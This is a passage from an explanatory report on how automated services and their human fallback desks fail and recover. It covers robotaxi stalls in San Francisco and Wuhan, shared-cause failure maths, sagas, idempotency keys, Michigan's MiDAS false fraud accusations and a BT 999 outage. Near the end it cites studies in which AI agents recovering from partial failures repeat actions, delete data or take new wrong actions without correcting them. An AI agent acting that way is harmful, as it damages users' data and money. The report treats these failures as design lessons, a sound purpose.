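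The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted before anyone corrected them. Waymo said only that response times were "longer than typical". According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo's representatives again would not say at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers the company has for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can work out how large a surge its desk could handle.

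The worst failure was on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, said in testimony quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that emergency dispatchers called it 31 times. One of them was on hold for 53 minutes, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also reports. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in confirmation requests also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline apparently had no separate capacity, so a dispatcher calling about a blocked fire engine had to wait longer because of requests from cars to confirm traffic lights.

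SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

The two sides also disagree about when the trouble began. Carroll told the supervisors that it started "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco, while Waymo says it began five hours into the outage. They may mean different moments, because Carroll spoke of the city going dark, and the sun sets there shortly before 5 p.m. in late December.

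Passengers had a similar experience on a smaller scale. One rider, an engineer named Riva, tried customer support for about three minutes from a stationary car, gave up because of the wait and walked the last few blocks, according to Fortune (2025). Giving up did him little harm because he was close to his destination and could get out safely, but in the support logs he would look the same as a passenger who had nowhere to go.

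Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation partly supports him. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. The number of requests was manageable when the fleet was small but became far too large as the fleet grew.

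Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that managers can act sooner than last time, when 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. It told the city that it had also given hotline dispatchers more training and set up a form of triage for operational problems. These changes fit the failure well, because most reduce or reorder the requests, but nobody will know whether they are enough until the next large outage or a realistic rehearsal of one.

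### The shared-cause calculation

San Francisco's blackout overloaded Waymo's desk but did not disable it. If one event can disable both the desk and the automation, a calculation that assumes they fail independently will be badly wrong.

Suppose the automation is down 1% of the time and the desk 2% of the time. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.02% of the time (0.01 × 0.02), which is less than two hours a year.

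Now suppose that a fifth of automation failures also take down the desk, perhaps because both depend on the same identity service. In the other four-fifths, the desk still has its own 2% chance of being down. Both are then down for

0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.00216

or about 0.2% of the time, which is 19 hours a year and about eleven times the first figure.

In general, the probability that the automation and the human desk both fail is p × (s + (1 − s) × d), where p is the automation's failure rate, s is the share of automation failures that also disable the desk, and d is the desk's own failure rate. Reliability engineers use a similar share, called a beta factor, for backup components that can fail together.

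The formula shows where to spend money. If the council halves the desk's own failure rate, from 2% to 1%, the result falls only from 0.216% to 0.208%. If it instead halves the share of failures that are shared, from 20% to 10%, the result falls to 0.118%. A second telephone supplier that does not depend on the identity service is therefore worth far more than a more reliable version of the first.

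Estimating s is difficult because large failures are rare. If the desk kept working in all ten of the outages the council reviewed, the true share of outages that also stop the desk could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Tracing what the desk depends on is a better start than waiting for more outages.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, failed across Wuhan on a Tuesday evening. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. of cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of stalled cars at 100 or more. The cars stopped where they were instead of pulling over, some in the fast lane of an expressway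 with traffic passing on both sides, according to Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026). Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending a few of them. Police reported no injuries.

The doors could open, but getting out on an elevated expressway at night was dangerous, so many passengers depended on the emergency button and the telephone. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes two of these passengers.

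- A man named Lu stopped in the middle of the Third Ring Road, with lorries speeding past. His video shows the system hanging up on his repeated calls to the number on the rear-seat screen. He reached customer service through a separate hotline, and it promised him a specialist. After nearly an hour nobody had come, so he called the police, who arrived at about 11 p.m. with an Apollo Go driver.
- A woman named Zhou called both the emergency contact and customer service for a long time before anyone answered. They also promised a specialist, who had not come an hour and a half later. Traffic police who were passing rescued her. Apollo Go charged her the full fare.

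Other accounts are similar, though some may come from the same people. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a livestreamer named Luka needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to get through, and that customer service then asked him to stay in the car. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who got through after more than 20 calls. A passenger quoted in Information Age's *system malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026) spoke to several agents who each said they had sent someone. At about half past ten, the system cancelled the order while the passenger was still on an overpass among dump trucks. The company could easily record a cancelled order as a closed case.

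One passenger had less trouble getting help. His screen showed that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the emergency button, and an agent answered within about a dozen seconds, offered a refund and let him get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

That call makes it hard to say which kind of failure this was. If the cars had lost all contact with the company, no emergency call from a car should have got through. Passengers described some calls failing and others connecting, which could happen if the lines were full or the network had partly failed. The desk also had little information. A customer service agent told City News Service that they knew of no widespread failure and could only look into it with a vehicle number.

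It was also short of people on the road. If a company has ten rescue crews and each needs 45 minutes to reach and move a car, moving a hundred cars would take seven and a half hours, however quickly the agents answered the phone. In both cities the police and fire services became the fallback in practice, and neither company had arranged to pay for or staff it. San Francisco officials and Waymo itself agree that the company relies too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

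Officials have still explained little about the incident. The Wuhan police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. Two days after the incident, the city's transport bureau said it would publish its conclusions. By early September, according to FintecDaily, the company had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, and no official report seems to have appeared since.

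Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown between the cars and the company's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). An automated message in one car also gave a "network issue" as the cause. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had lost their link to the cloud and stopped as a precaution, but it named no official source. A lost link is the most plausible explanation. If the emergency button used the same link, Wuhan would be a shared-cause failure, but neither the lost link nor the button's reliance on it is confirmed.

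Regulators acted before any finding appeared. Wang and Woo (2026), in *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests*, report that three national ministries told local governments to inspect their road tests. According to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026), China then stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. It resumed in July. Apollo Go returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan in August. In late November it was still running road tests there to prepare for a phased commercial return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

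Under a draft national safety standard completed in June, a car may use remote help but must not depend on it to drive, and must be able to make a safe stop by itself when communications or remote help fail (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). For someone in a fast lane, this is much better than a faster hotline, because the harm deadline may be a few minutes away. A car stopped in fast traffic is not in a safe hold, because the passenger is still in danger.

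Apollo Go took a different approach in August, when it updated its terms to list network failures, power failures and cyber attacks as known risks that users accept when they order a ride, FintecDaily reports. That may affect who pays afterwards, but it does not help passengers stranded on an expressway.

### Fewer requests in a better order

During a fault, a service can reduce the load on its human desk by removing people's need to contact it. In the queue example, the desk can keep up as long as no more than 12% of contacts need a person. If the identity service fails, the council could extend every deadline that depends on it and text the people affected that they don't need to do anything until a stated date. Many of them would then have no reason to call.

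But the message has to be true. If the council tells the tenant that her payment is safe and then misses the payment run, it has removed her from the queue and left her stranded. Removing Waymo's confirmation requests carries a similar risk, because some of them may have prevented a bad decision at a dark junction. Before removing a request, the operator should check what staff did with past ones. If they approved 999 in 1,000 without changing anything, the request is a good candidate for removal, unless the one they changed would otherwise have caused a serious accident.

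Sorting callers by harm deadline changes who waits, though it doesn't shorten the queue. Suppose a tenth of the 1,200 people in the fault hour will suffer serious harm if they don't get help that day. The desk can handle 240 people an hour, so it can serve all 120 urgent callers almost at once. If urgent cases keep arriving at the ordinary rate of 20 an hour, the last of the other callers waits about 4 hours and 22 minutes instead of 4 hours, which is a small extra delay for people who can wait.

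Staff need to know each case's deadline before they answer the telephone. The council asks for the rent date in its suspension notice, so staff can sort cases by that date instead of asking callers whether they are urgent. They also need a quick way to move callers up the list when they give a new reason, such as an eviction notice. A case whose deadline has passed should go behind one that staff can still resolve in time, as long as someone else has started on the remedy for the missed deadline. If staff always take the earliest deadline first, they can spend an overloaded day on cases that are already too late and miss the next deadlines as well.

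Call-backs add no capacity either, but they give the council a list of the 940 people who would otherwise have hung up, which it can sort by deadline. They also prevent much of the redialling. The promised call-back time has to be calculated from the length of the list and the desk's capacity. With 960 people on the list and 240 places an hour, the council can offer the last person a call in about four desk hours if staff work in order, or later if urgent cases go first. The Wuhan screen promised staff in five minutes, either without such a calculation or with one that assumed only one car had broken down.

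Reserve staff shorten the backlog the most. If they double the desk after the fault, they clear the whole backlog in about three and a half hours, using 82 staff hours. Four permanent extra staff use 32 hours every eight-hour day and take more than three times as long to clear it. On-call reserves therefore need far fewer staff hours if faults are rare, but they have to arrive quickly, have working logins and know the job. Councils could share a reserve, though this will fail if a fault at a shared supplier hits them all on the same morning.

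A hotline for people in danger or for emergency crews needs its own staff. San Francisco's dispatchers had a special number to call and still had to wait. Hotline staff will often be idle, but if a manager moves them to ordinary calls during a surge, the hotline will be short of staff just when people need it.

### Separate systems and paper

Better sorting does not help if desk staff cannot open the list. To find shared causes of failure, the council can check which parts of the automated route the desk also needs.

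| What fails | How it also stops the desk | A separate way to work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Staff cannot confirm who is calling | Passport at the counter, or questions from a saved copy of the file |
| Staff login system | Nobody can open the case system | A few emergency accounts on another login system |
| Internet connection | Calls travel over the same line as the data | Mobile phones with a different network and a published number |
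| Staff case system | Staff can talk but cannot see or change anything | A copy of the urgent cases, saved each night |
| Payment run | Staff can approve but no money moves | A small manual payment facility at the bank |
| Electricity in the building | Everything stops at once | A second site, or staff at home in another area |

Separation has to go further than the supplier's name. Two telephone companies may rent the same cable or the same cloud data centre, and the council will learn this only if it asks them. Duplicates also cost money and create risks of their own. An emergency account that nobody has used for a year may have an expired password, and one that works is attractive to a thief. The council can limit the damage by restricting what each account can do and checking every use afterwards. It should also use the separate systems regularly for ordinary work, since a fallback that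 staff open only in an emergency is likely to be out of date. (Live drills are a matter for later.)

Paper is the last resort, and its main weakness is speed. If a case takes 20 minutes on paper instead of six, the 24 staff can handle 72 an hour, far below the ordinary 200 and too few for the 120 urgent callers in the fault hour. So paper works only for a short list of actions for people who cannot wait. For the council, these are probably confirming an identity at the counter, recording that evidence has arrived, and ordering one payment at the old rate.

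For this to work, each office needs a printed or offline list of everyone with a deadline in the next few days, including the amount due and a way to reach them. Staff also need written authority to pay up to a set limit without approval from the case system. The list contains sensitive information, so staff should keep it in a locked cabinet or an encrypted file and destroy the old copy when the new one arrives.

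The safest measures work without the desk, just as a car that can pull over by itself does not need anyone to answer. The default payment in the council's guarantee goes out on a set date, but it protects the tenant only if a failure at the desk cannot block it. The council could schedule the payment when it suspends her benefit and require an officer to cancel it after deciding against her. She would then still get paid if everyone at the desk lost access for two days.

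### Fewer staff with less practice

Automation that works well makes the desk smaller. Suppose the contractor improves its software so that only 5% of contacts need a person, and cuts the staff from 24 to 12. The desk is as busy as before, so callers notice little difference on an ordinary day. But a fault that sends 60% of contacts to the desk still produces 1,200 cases in an hour. Twelve staff can handle 120, so 1,080 people are left waiting. Once the fault is fixed, the desk has room for only 20 extra cases an hour, so the backlog takes 54 hours to clear instead of 24.

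The contractor should therefore set the desk's size from the fault as well as the ordinary day. If it wants to clear the backlog within H hours, it needs a capacity of at least

c = (λ* × T + λ × H) / (T + H)

With an eight-hour limit, the desk in the original example needs 32 staff to handle 311 cases an hour. After the software improves, it needs 23 staff to handle 222. The improvement halves the ordinary work but cuts the staff needed by only about 28%. Some of these staff can be trained reserves with other jobs, but the contractor cannot count everything it saves on an ordinary day as a real saving.

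The payments company Klarna went through part of this cycle. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The following year its chief executive said too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. Recruiting takes months, so it can't provide extra staff during a fault that lasts an hour.

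Skill is harder to see than headcount. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem among people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator takes over only when something unusual happens, which calls for more skill than the routine work. But because the machine does the routine work, the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, where people rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training.

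Some recent evidence of this loss comes from doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied specialists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of the drop, and checking a benefit claim is a different skill. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

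Even a modest loss of speed can leave the desk unable to keep up. If staff who are out of practice need eight minutes for a case instead of six, the original desk of 24 handles 180 cases an hour. On an ordinary day 200 arrive each hour, so the backlog never clears. Experience also affects what staff think to check. HMRC, for example, dropped a payroll check when temporary staff replaced experienced ones.

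The council can keep staff in practice by having them do some of the work that the automation could do. Suppose each of the 24 officers works out the entitlement by hand for two routine claims a day, at 20 minutes a claim. That takes 16 of the day's 192 staff hours, or about 8%, and the desk already has twice that much idle time on an ordinary day. The council can also compare the officers' answers with the software's to get the accuracy figures it needs for its escalation threshold. A manager who sees idle time as waste will want to cut it, so the council should write the practice hours into the contract.

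## Undo half-finished steps and repair the harm

Even with a working desk, an officer may open a case and find that the software has left it half done. Suppose the tenant's payslip proves the income record wrong. The council's software cannot edit a suspended claim, so it has to close the old claim, open a new one with the right income, order the payment, and write to the tenant and her landlord. It crashes after closing the old claim, before opening the new one.

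The tenant is now worse off than before the council began to help her. While her claim was suspended, an officer could reinstate it in one step, and the default payment in the council's guarantee could still go out. Now the claim is closed, so the payment run skips it, and staff who look her up see what looks like a finished case. If the new claim counts only from the day someone opens it, she also loses payment for the weeks in between.

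### Sagas and compensating actions

Databases usually prevent this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a transaction that runs for a long time ties up the database and delays everyone else's work. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, which they called a saga. Either every step succeeds, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part that took effect. If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ, a saga normally ends in one of two ways:

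T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

In the second, the process stops after step j and the system undoes the finished steps in reverse order.

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Close the old claim | Reopen it from the day it closed | Another program has already read "closed" and acted on it |
| Open the new claim | Cancel it as opened in error | Another agency has copied it |
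| Order the payment | Cancel the order, or recover the money later | The tenant has spent the money on rent |
| Write to the tenant and landlord | Send a correction | The landlord has acted on the first letter |

The last column exists because other people and programs can see each step as soon as it finishes, without waiting for the whole saga.

Compensation also works for a step that looked right at the time. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) considers transactions that a system completed correctly by its own rules but that turn out to be mistakes for reasons outside the system. The tenant's suspension is an example, since the software followed its rules but the income record was wrong.

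A saga keeps the records consistent, but reopening the tenant's old claim leaves her suspended again, with less time before her rent is due. So the council should first try to finish the remaining steps, and reopen the old claim only if it can't finish before the payment run. The software should also prepare the new claim first and close the old one only when the new one is ready to pay, so that a crash in the middle leaves her with a claim that staff can still use.

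### A payment with no reply

The payment step is the hardest to repair. At 11:40 on Thursday, twenty minutes before the last payment run that can cover the rent, the council's software sends the bank an order for £150. The connection drops before the bank replies, so the order may have gone through or may never have arrived.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists what can go wrong if the software acts without finding out whether the payment went through. If it sends the order again, it may pay twice. If it marks the payment as made, the tenant may get nothing. If it reverses the payment, it may take back £150 that she never received. Waiting avoids all three mistakes, but it leaves her without the rent at noon.

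The usual solution is a request identifier, which engineers call an idempotency key. The software attaches the same identifier to every attempt at a payment. The bank carries out only one order with that identifier and answers any repeat with the original result. The identifier has to come from what the council owes, such as "claim 4417, week 12". If the software makes up a new one for each attempt, the bank will treat the second order as a new payment. An officer who pays through the manual facility needs to use the same identifier.

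If the bank doesn't support identifiers, the software can check the account before it repeats anything, but this works only when the account is up to date. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) explains that a system may not show a successful action immediately, so checking too soon can make it look as if the action failed.

Waiting longer before the check reduces the risk of paying twice but cannot remove it, as *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) proves. Suppose a recovery method always completes the payment within some time T when the first order was lost. If the first order is only slow and arrives well after T, it looks the same as a lost one until then, so the method sends a second order and the tenant gets paid twice. If both orders share an identifier, the late one has no effect.

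Without one, the council has to choose which mistake to risk. On the cost scale from the escalation thresholds, wrongly leaving the tenant unpaid costs 500 and wrongly paying her costs 20. If p is the probability that the first order failed, the council should pay again when

p × 500 > (1 − p) × 20

which means when p is above about 4%.

Suppose it pays again and both orders go through, so the tenant has £150 too much. The compensating action is to deduct £150 from a later payment. The software sends the deduction, gets no reply, tries again, and deducts £150 twice. The tenant is now £150 short, and a program that tries to fix this could make the same mistake again.

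A compensating action therefore needs the same protection as the step it reverses. It should have its own identifier, linked to the payment it reverses, and the software should confirm that this payment exists before taking anything back. After three failed attempts, the software should stop, leave the money in the tenant's account and pass the case to the named officer. The deductions should be small, perhaps £15 a week for ten weeks, because the tenant may have spent the extra £150 before anyone told her it was a mistake.

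A failure still counts if it is repaired later. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* counts every excess action as a duplicate, even if the agent later reversed it. A council that checks only final balances would miss a tenant who was £150 short on the day her rent was due and got the money back a week later.

### Why preventing duplicates is not enough

An identifier stops a second payment, but the council can't tell from it whether the first one arrived. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured this difference by interrupting AI agents' actions.

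Two language models, glm-5-3-flash and deepseek-v4-1-flash, each gave two responses to each of 24 invented cases. Xu saved these 96 responses and replayed them in every trial, so the experiment tested the software that carries out an agent's decisions rather than the decisions. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case between states. A separate record at the receiving system showed what had really happened. Xu injected ten kinds of fault.

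| Fault | Equivalent at the council |
|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated permission | The officer's authority to pay has expired |
| Crash after reserving the action | The software logs that it will pay, then stops |
| Crash just before the action | It stops as it is about to send the order |
| Lost or late reply | The bank pays but the council hears nothing |
| Crash after the action | The bank pays and the software stops before logging it |
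| Error saving evidence | The council cannot store the bank's receipt |
| Error marking the action complete | The ledger still shows the payment as in progress |
| Pause or sudden stop | The supplier restarts the server |
| Repeated request | The same order arrives twice |
| Altered evidence | Someone edits the payment record |

Xu compared four versions of the software. The simplest carried out every action without checking for valid permission. The second refused actions without valid permission, and the third also kept its permissions and an ordinary log on disk. The full version added a ledger of intended and completed actions, identifiers that the receiving system checked, sealed evidence, and reconciliation, which means checking the receiving system after a crash to find out what it had done. Xu also removed parts of the full version to see what each contributed. Xu ran 7,513 trials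 on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, and the counts below were identical on both.

| Version | Repeated actions | Action happened but ledger had no final entry | Outcome unknown | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 | No recovery function |
| Full version without the ledger | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
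| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 | 300 of 300 |

Without reconciliation, the software never repeated an action, but whenever it crashed after an action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. (The recovery figure for that version comes from a follow-up experiment on lost and late replies, on Linux.) In the tenant's case, the bank would correctly refuse to pay her twice, but nobody at the council could tell her whether it had paid her at all.

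In the follow-up, the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 would all have moved a case from one state to another, and the receiving system rejected the second attempt because the case was no longer in the required state. The council can get the same protection with little effort by making instructions conditional, such as "close this claim only if it is open".

Checking that each action had valid permission blocked all 100 unauthorised actions that the simplest version had let through, and did not slow the software down. Sealing the evidence exposed all 89 alterations that Xu could confirm, while none were exposed without the seal. But the full version handled only 42 actions a second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest version. That is still about 150,000 an hour, easily enough for a council's weekly payments.

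The more worrying drawback was that the full version left 75 of 100 actions unfinished when Xu injected errors in saving evidence, because it did not mark an action complete without that evidence. The council should let an officer finish such a case from the bank's statement, so that a missing receipt doesn't delay someone's rent.

The perfect scores are weak evidence of how often a live service would recover. Xu built every version and the receiving system, which always honoured the identifiers, and ran each trial on a single machine. The trials also reused the same 24 cases, so they amount to far fewer than 7,513 independent tests. The distinction between preventing repeats and knowing the outcome is much more reliable than the exact rates.

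### When every step succeeds

A chain can also fail without an error message. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the trip and gets the hotel money back, but the flight is non-refundable. A log of individual steps would show two successful bookings and a successful cancellation.

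Besides the three mistakes at the payment step, they describe five patterns of this kind. In the tenant's case, they could look like this:

- Residue: the council cancels the new claim, but a contractor goes on recovering an overpayment based on it.
- Premature action: a letter tells her that the benefit is back, and then the officer refuses the claim.
- Contaminated action: the software pays her using an entitlement from a draft claim that staff later cancel.
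- Conflicting actions: an officer and the chat agent both change her income, and the result depends on whose change arrives last.
- Phantom compensation: the council withdraws the suspension, but her landlord has already started eviction proceedings because of it.

The council can detect most of these by checking the whole case at the end. There should be exactly one open claim and one payment for the week, no debt recovery, and letters that match the decision. The landlord's reaction will not be recorded in the council's own systems, so someone has to ask the tenant.

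Suppliers often don't provide the information needed for repair. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that servers offer through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. The standard lets a supplier label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world. These labels have no field for a request identifier, a way to look up an outcome or a compensating action. Some tools may offer these, but an agent has to find that out separately for each tool. The council should therefore require all three in its contracts.

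It should also write the compensating actions itself instead of letting an agent improvise them. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied runs in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes. They estimate that 24.6% of these partial failures led to a harmful recovery that the agent never corrected. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, while the rest deleted data or took a new wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that flagged repeated calls caught only 41% of the harm.

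### Michigan's fraud accusations

By the time the records are corrected, a person may have lost money, time or a home. In Michigan, repairing that harm took most of a decade. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used an automated system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. The agency demanded repayment with penalties and took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

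About 40,000 people were wrongly accused of fraud, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency reviewed 62,784 cases that had not been appealed. It reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those in cases the computer had passed to an investigator, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). That makes about 44,000 reversals, some of them for the same person. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier state review of purely automated decisions (Associated Press, 2017).

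The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid benefits but had not intended fraud. They might still have owed the overpayment, but not the fraud penalty.

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, when he owed nothing. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before resolving his protest. In September 2015 it looked at the information he had sent and declared its findings void. It later returned his money.

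Most people waited longer. The agency finished its review in August 2017, two years after it stopped making automated fraud findings. By February 2019 it had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, an average of about $520, and was asking the public to help find around 500 others, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

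The refunds did not cover the foreclosures, bankruptcies and repossessed cars that Carr describes. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the state fought against paying further damages until its Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could seek them. A $20 million settlement followed in October, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

### Safe hold in practice

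A safe hold could have prevented much of this by stopping collection until someone had checked the accusation. The agency adopted part of this idea. Under a 2017 agreement, it would continue to delay collection while a fraud appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

But only 4,955 of the 67,739 cases from the MiDAS period, about 7%, went through appeals. Some people never knew there was anything to appeal. Teddy Broe, the other main plaintiff, missed the agency's messages because it had sent them to an online account he no longer used. A hold should therefore start with the accusation and last at least until the council has confirmed that the notice reached the person.

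For the tenant, a safe hold would work as follows.

1. The case system blocks debt recovery, penalties and automatic closure. The programs that carry out these actions must check for the hold themselves, because Bauserman's protest did not stop the seizure of his refund.
2. The council protects her rent. The guarantee provides one default payment, and a supervisor has to approve another if the hold outlasts it.
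3. One officer owns the hold and sets a date to review it. If that date passes without a decision, the hold continues and the case goes to a supervisor.
4. The officer writes to the landlord, with the tenant's permission, to explain that the council is checking the claim and when it will decide.

The council cannot order the landlord to wait, so the letter protects her much less than the payment does. If the council stops its own penalties but sends her no money, she can still face penalties from others.

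### Deadlines, records and compensation

A hold stops new harm, but the council also has to restore what people have already lost. Lost time is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the tenant has 30 days to request a review, and the document store fails at the end of day 28 and returns five days later. If the council adds five days to her deadline, she has two days to use the service while everyone else is trying to use it too. A minimum of ten working days after the service returns would be fairer. Someone who never received the notice, like Broe, should get the full period from the day it reaches them. Michigan at first rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered.

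A time limit on filing claims also restricted who could share in Michigan's settlement. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that the class could include only people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). This left 8,205 eligible people. Only 3,206 of them filed a claim, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), so about 5,000 got nothing from the settlement. The council should pay people from its own records wherever it can, as its guarantee promises, instead of asking them to apply.

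Wrong records can keep causing harm after the council has corrected its own copy. Carr writes that people accused by MiDAS were still failing credit checks in 2024. The state had also brought criminal charges against some claimants, and in 2017 it dropped them against 186 people (WKAR, 2017). The council should therefore log everyone it sends a damaging record to, send each of them the correction and ask for confirmation. It should check again after the next data exchange, because the agency that supplied the tenant's wrong income could send it again.

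Compensation has to cover more than the missing benefit. The Michigan settlement set aside about $8.8 million for economic losses, roughly $2,700 per claimant, and paid a further $4,131 on average to 969 people who had suffered hardship such as bankruptcy or eviction. About $6.6 million went to lawyers. If the tenant's late rent leads to a £30 fee, the council can repay it within a week at little cost, but no later payment will fully repair the damage of losing her home.

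Staff also need a way to grant the remedy. In a later dispute over unemployment overpayments in Michigan, people could ask the agency to waive the debt if the agency had made the mistake. But according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, the agency had no form for these requests and told staff they could not review them until new software arrived in summer 2026. Meanwhile, collection letters had gone to more than 350,000 people. A manual procedure would have been slow, but people could have used it.

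### The risk of abuse

One objection to a hold is that people who owe money will dispute everything to avoid paying. Palmer (2025), the director of Michigan's unemployment agency, writes in *Unemployment agency balances legal duty with support for claimants* that the agency must protect the trust fund that pays benefits. Michigan already had reason to worry before MiDAS. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and an audit found that it may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

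Whether a hold is worth its cost depends mostly on how accurate the accusations are. Let q be the share of penalties that are correct, A the size of a penalty, d the share of correct penalties that the agency never collects because of the delay, and h the average harm from collecting a wrong one. A hold is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × h > q × d × A

Suppose a penalty is $1,000 and delaying collection means the agency loses 10% of the correct penalties. About 15% of Michigan's computer-only findings survived the review, so a hold on those would cost $15 per accusation and be worthwhile if a wrong collection does more than about $18 of harm. If 95% of accusations were correct, the hold would cost $95 per accusation, and a wrong collection would have to do more than $1,900 of harm to justify it. Michigan's hardship awards averaged about $1,250 across all 3,206 claimants, so by that rough measure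 a hold would cost an agency that accurate slightly more than the harm it prevented.

Limits on the hold can change that result by reducing the loss from delay.

- The debt stays on record. The hold delays collection and penalties, and the person pays later if the accusation proves correct.
- Each accusation gets one hold, and a second requires new evidence.
- The hold ends when an officer decides the case. Once the council has confirmed that the person received the notice, they cannot extend it by not replying.
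- Any payments during the hold go to the bank account already on file, up to a fixed total.
- An officer can end the hold early if there is specific evidence of a stolen identity or organised fraud, but has to record the reason and tell the person how to challenge it.

If these limits cut the loss from delay in half, to 5%, a hold at the accurate agency is worthwhile when a wrong collection causes more than $950 of harm.

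## Choose the fault combinations and define a pass

The council now has a human desk, a way to hold a case and a way to repair one. Each can pass its own test while the tenant still misses her rent. Suppose testers switch off the document store for two days. The tenant can't upload her payslip, so she calls the desk, an officer accepts it by email, and her benefit resumes. The testers then restore the store and switch off the telephone line. She uploads the payslip and doesn't need to call. Both tests pass, but she would be stranded if the store and the telephone line failed together, and nobody has tested that.

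Combined faults are two or more failures in the chain or its fallback at the same time. They are easy to miss because a working fallback hides the first fault. If the telephone line breaks in a quiet week, few claimants notice until the document store breaks as well.

BT, which connects calls to 999, the UK's emergency number, had several faults at once on 25 June 2023. According to Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024), a configuration error made call handlers' systems restart whenever a call arrived. BT tried to switch to its disaster recovery platform, but the team was unfamiliar with the process and the instructions were poor. The failed attempt turned a partial fault into a total outage. The platform took over almost two and a half hours after the first fault, and then had trouble handling the demand. Nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers failed.

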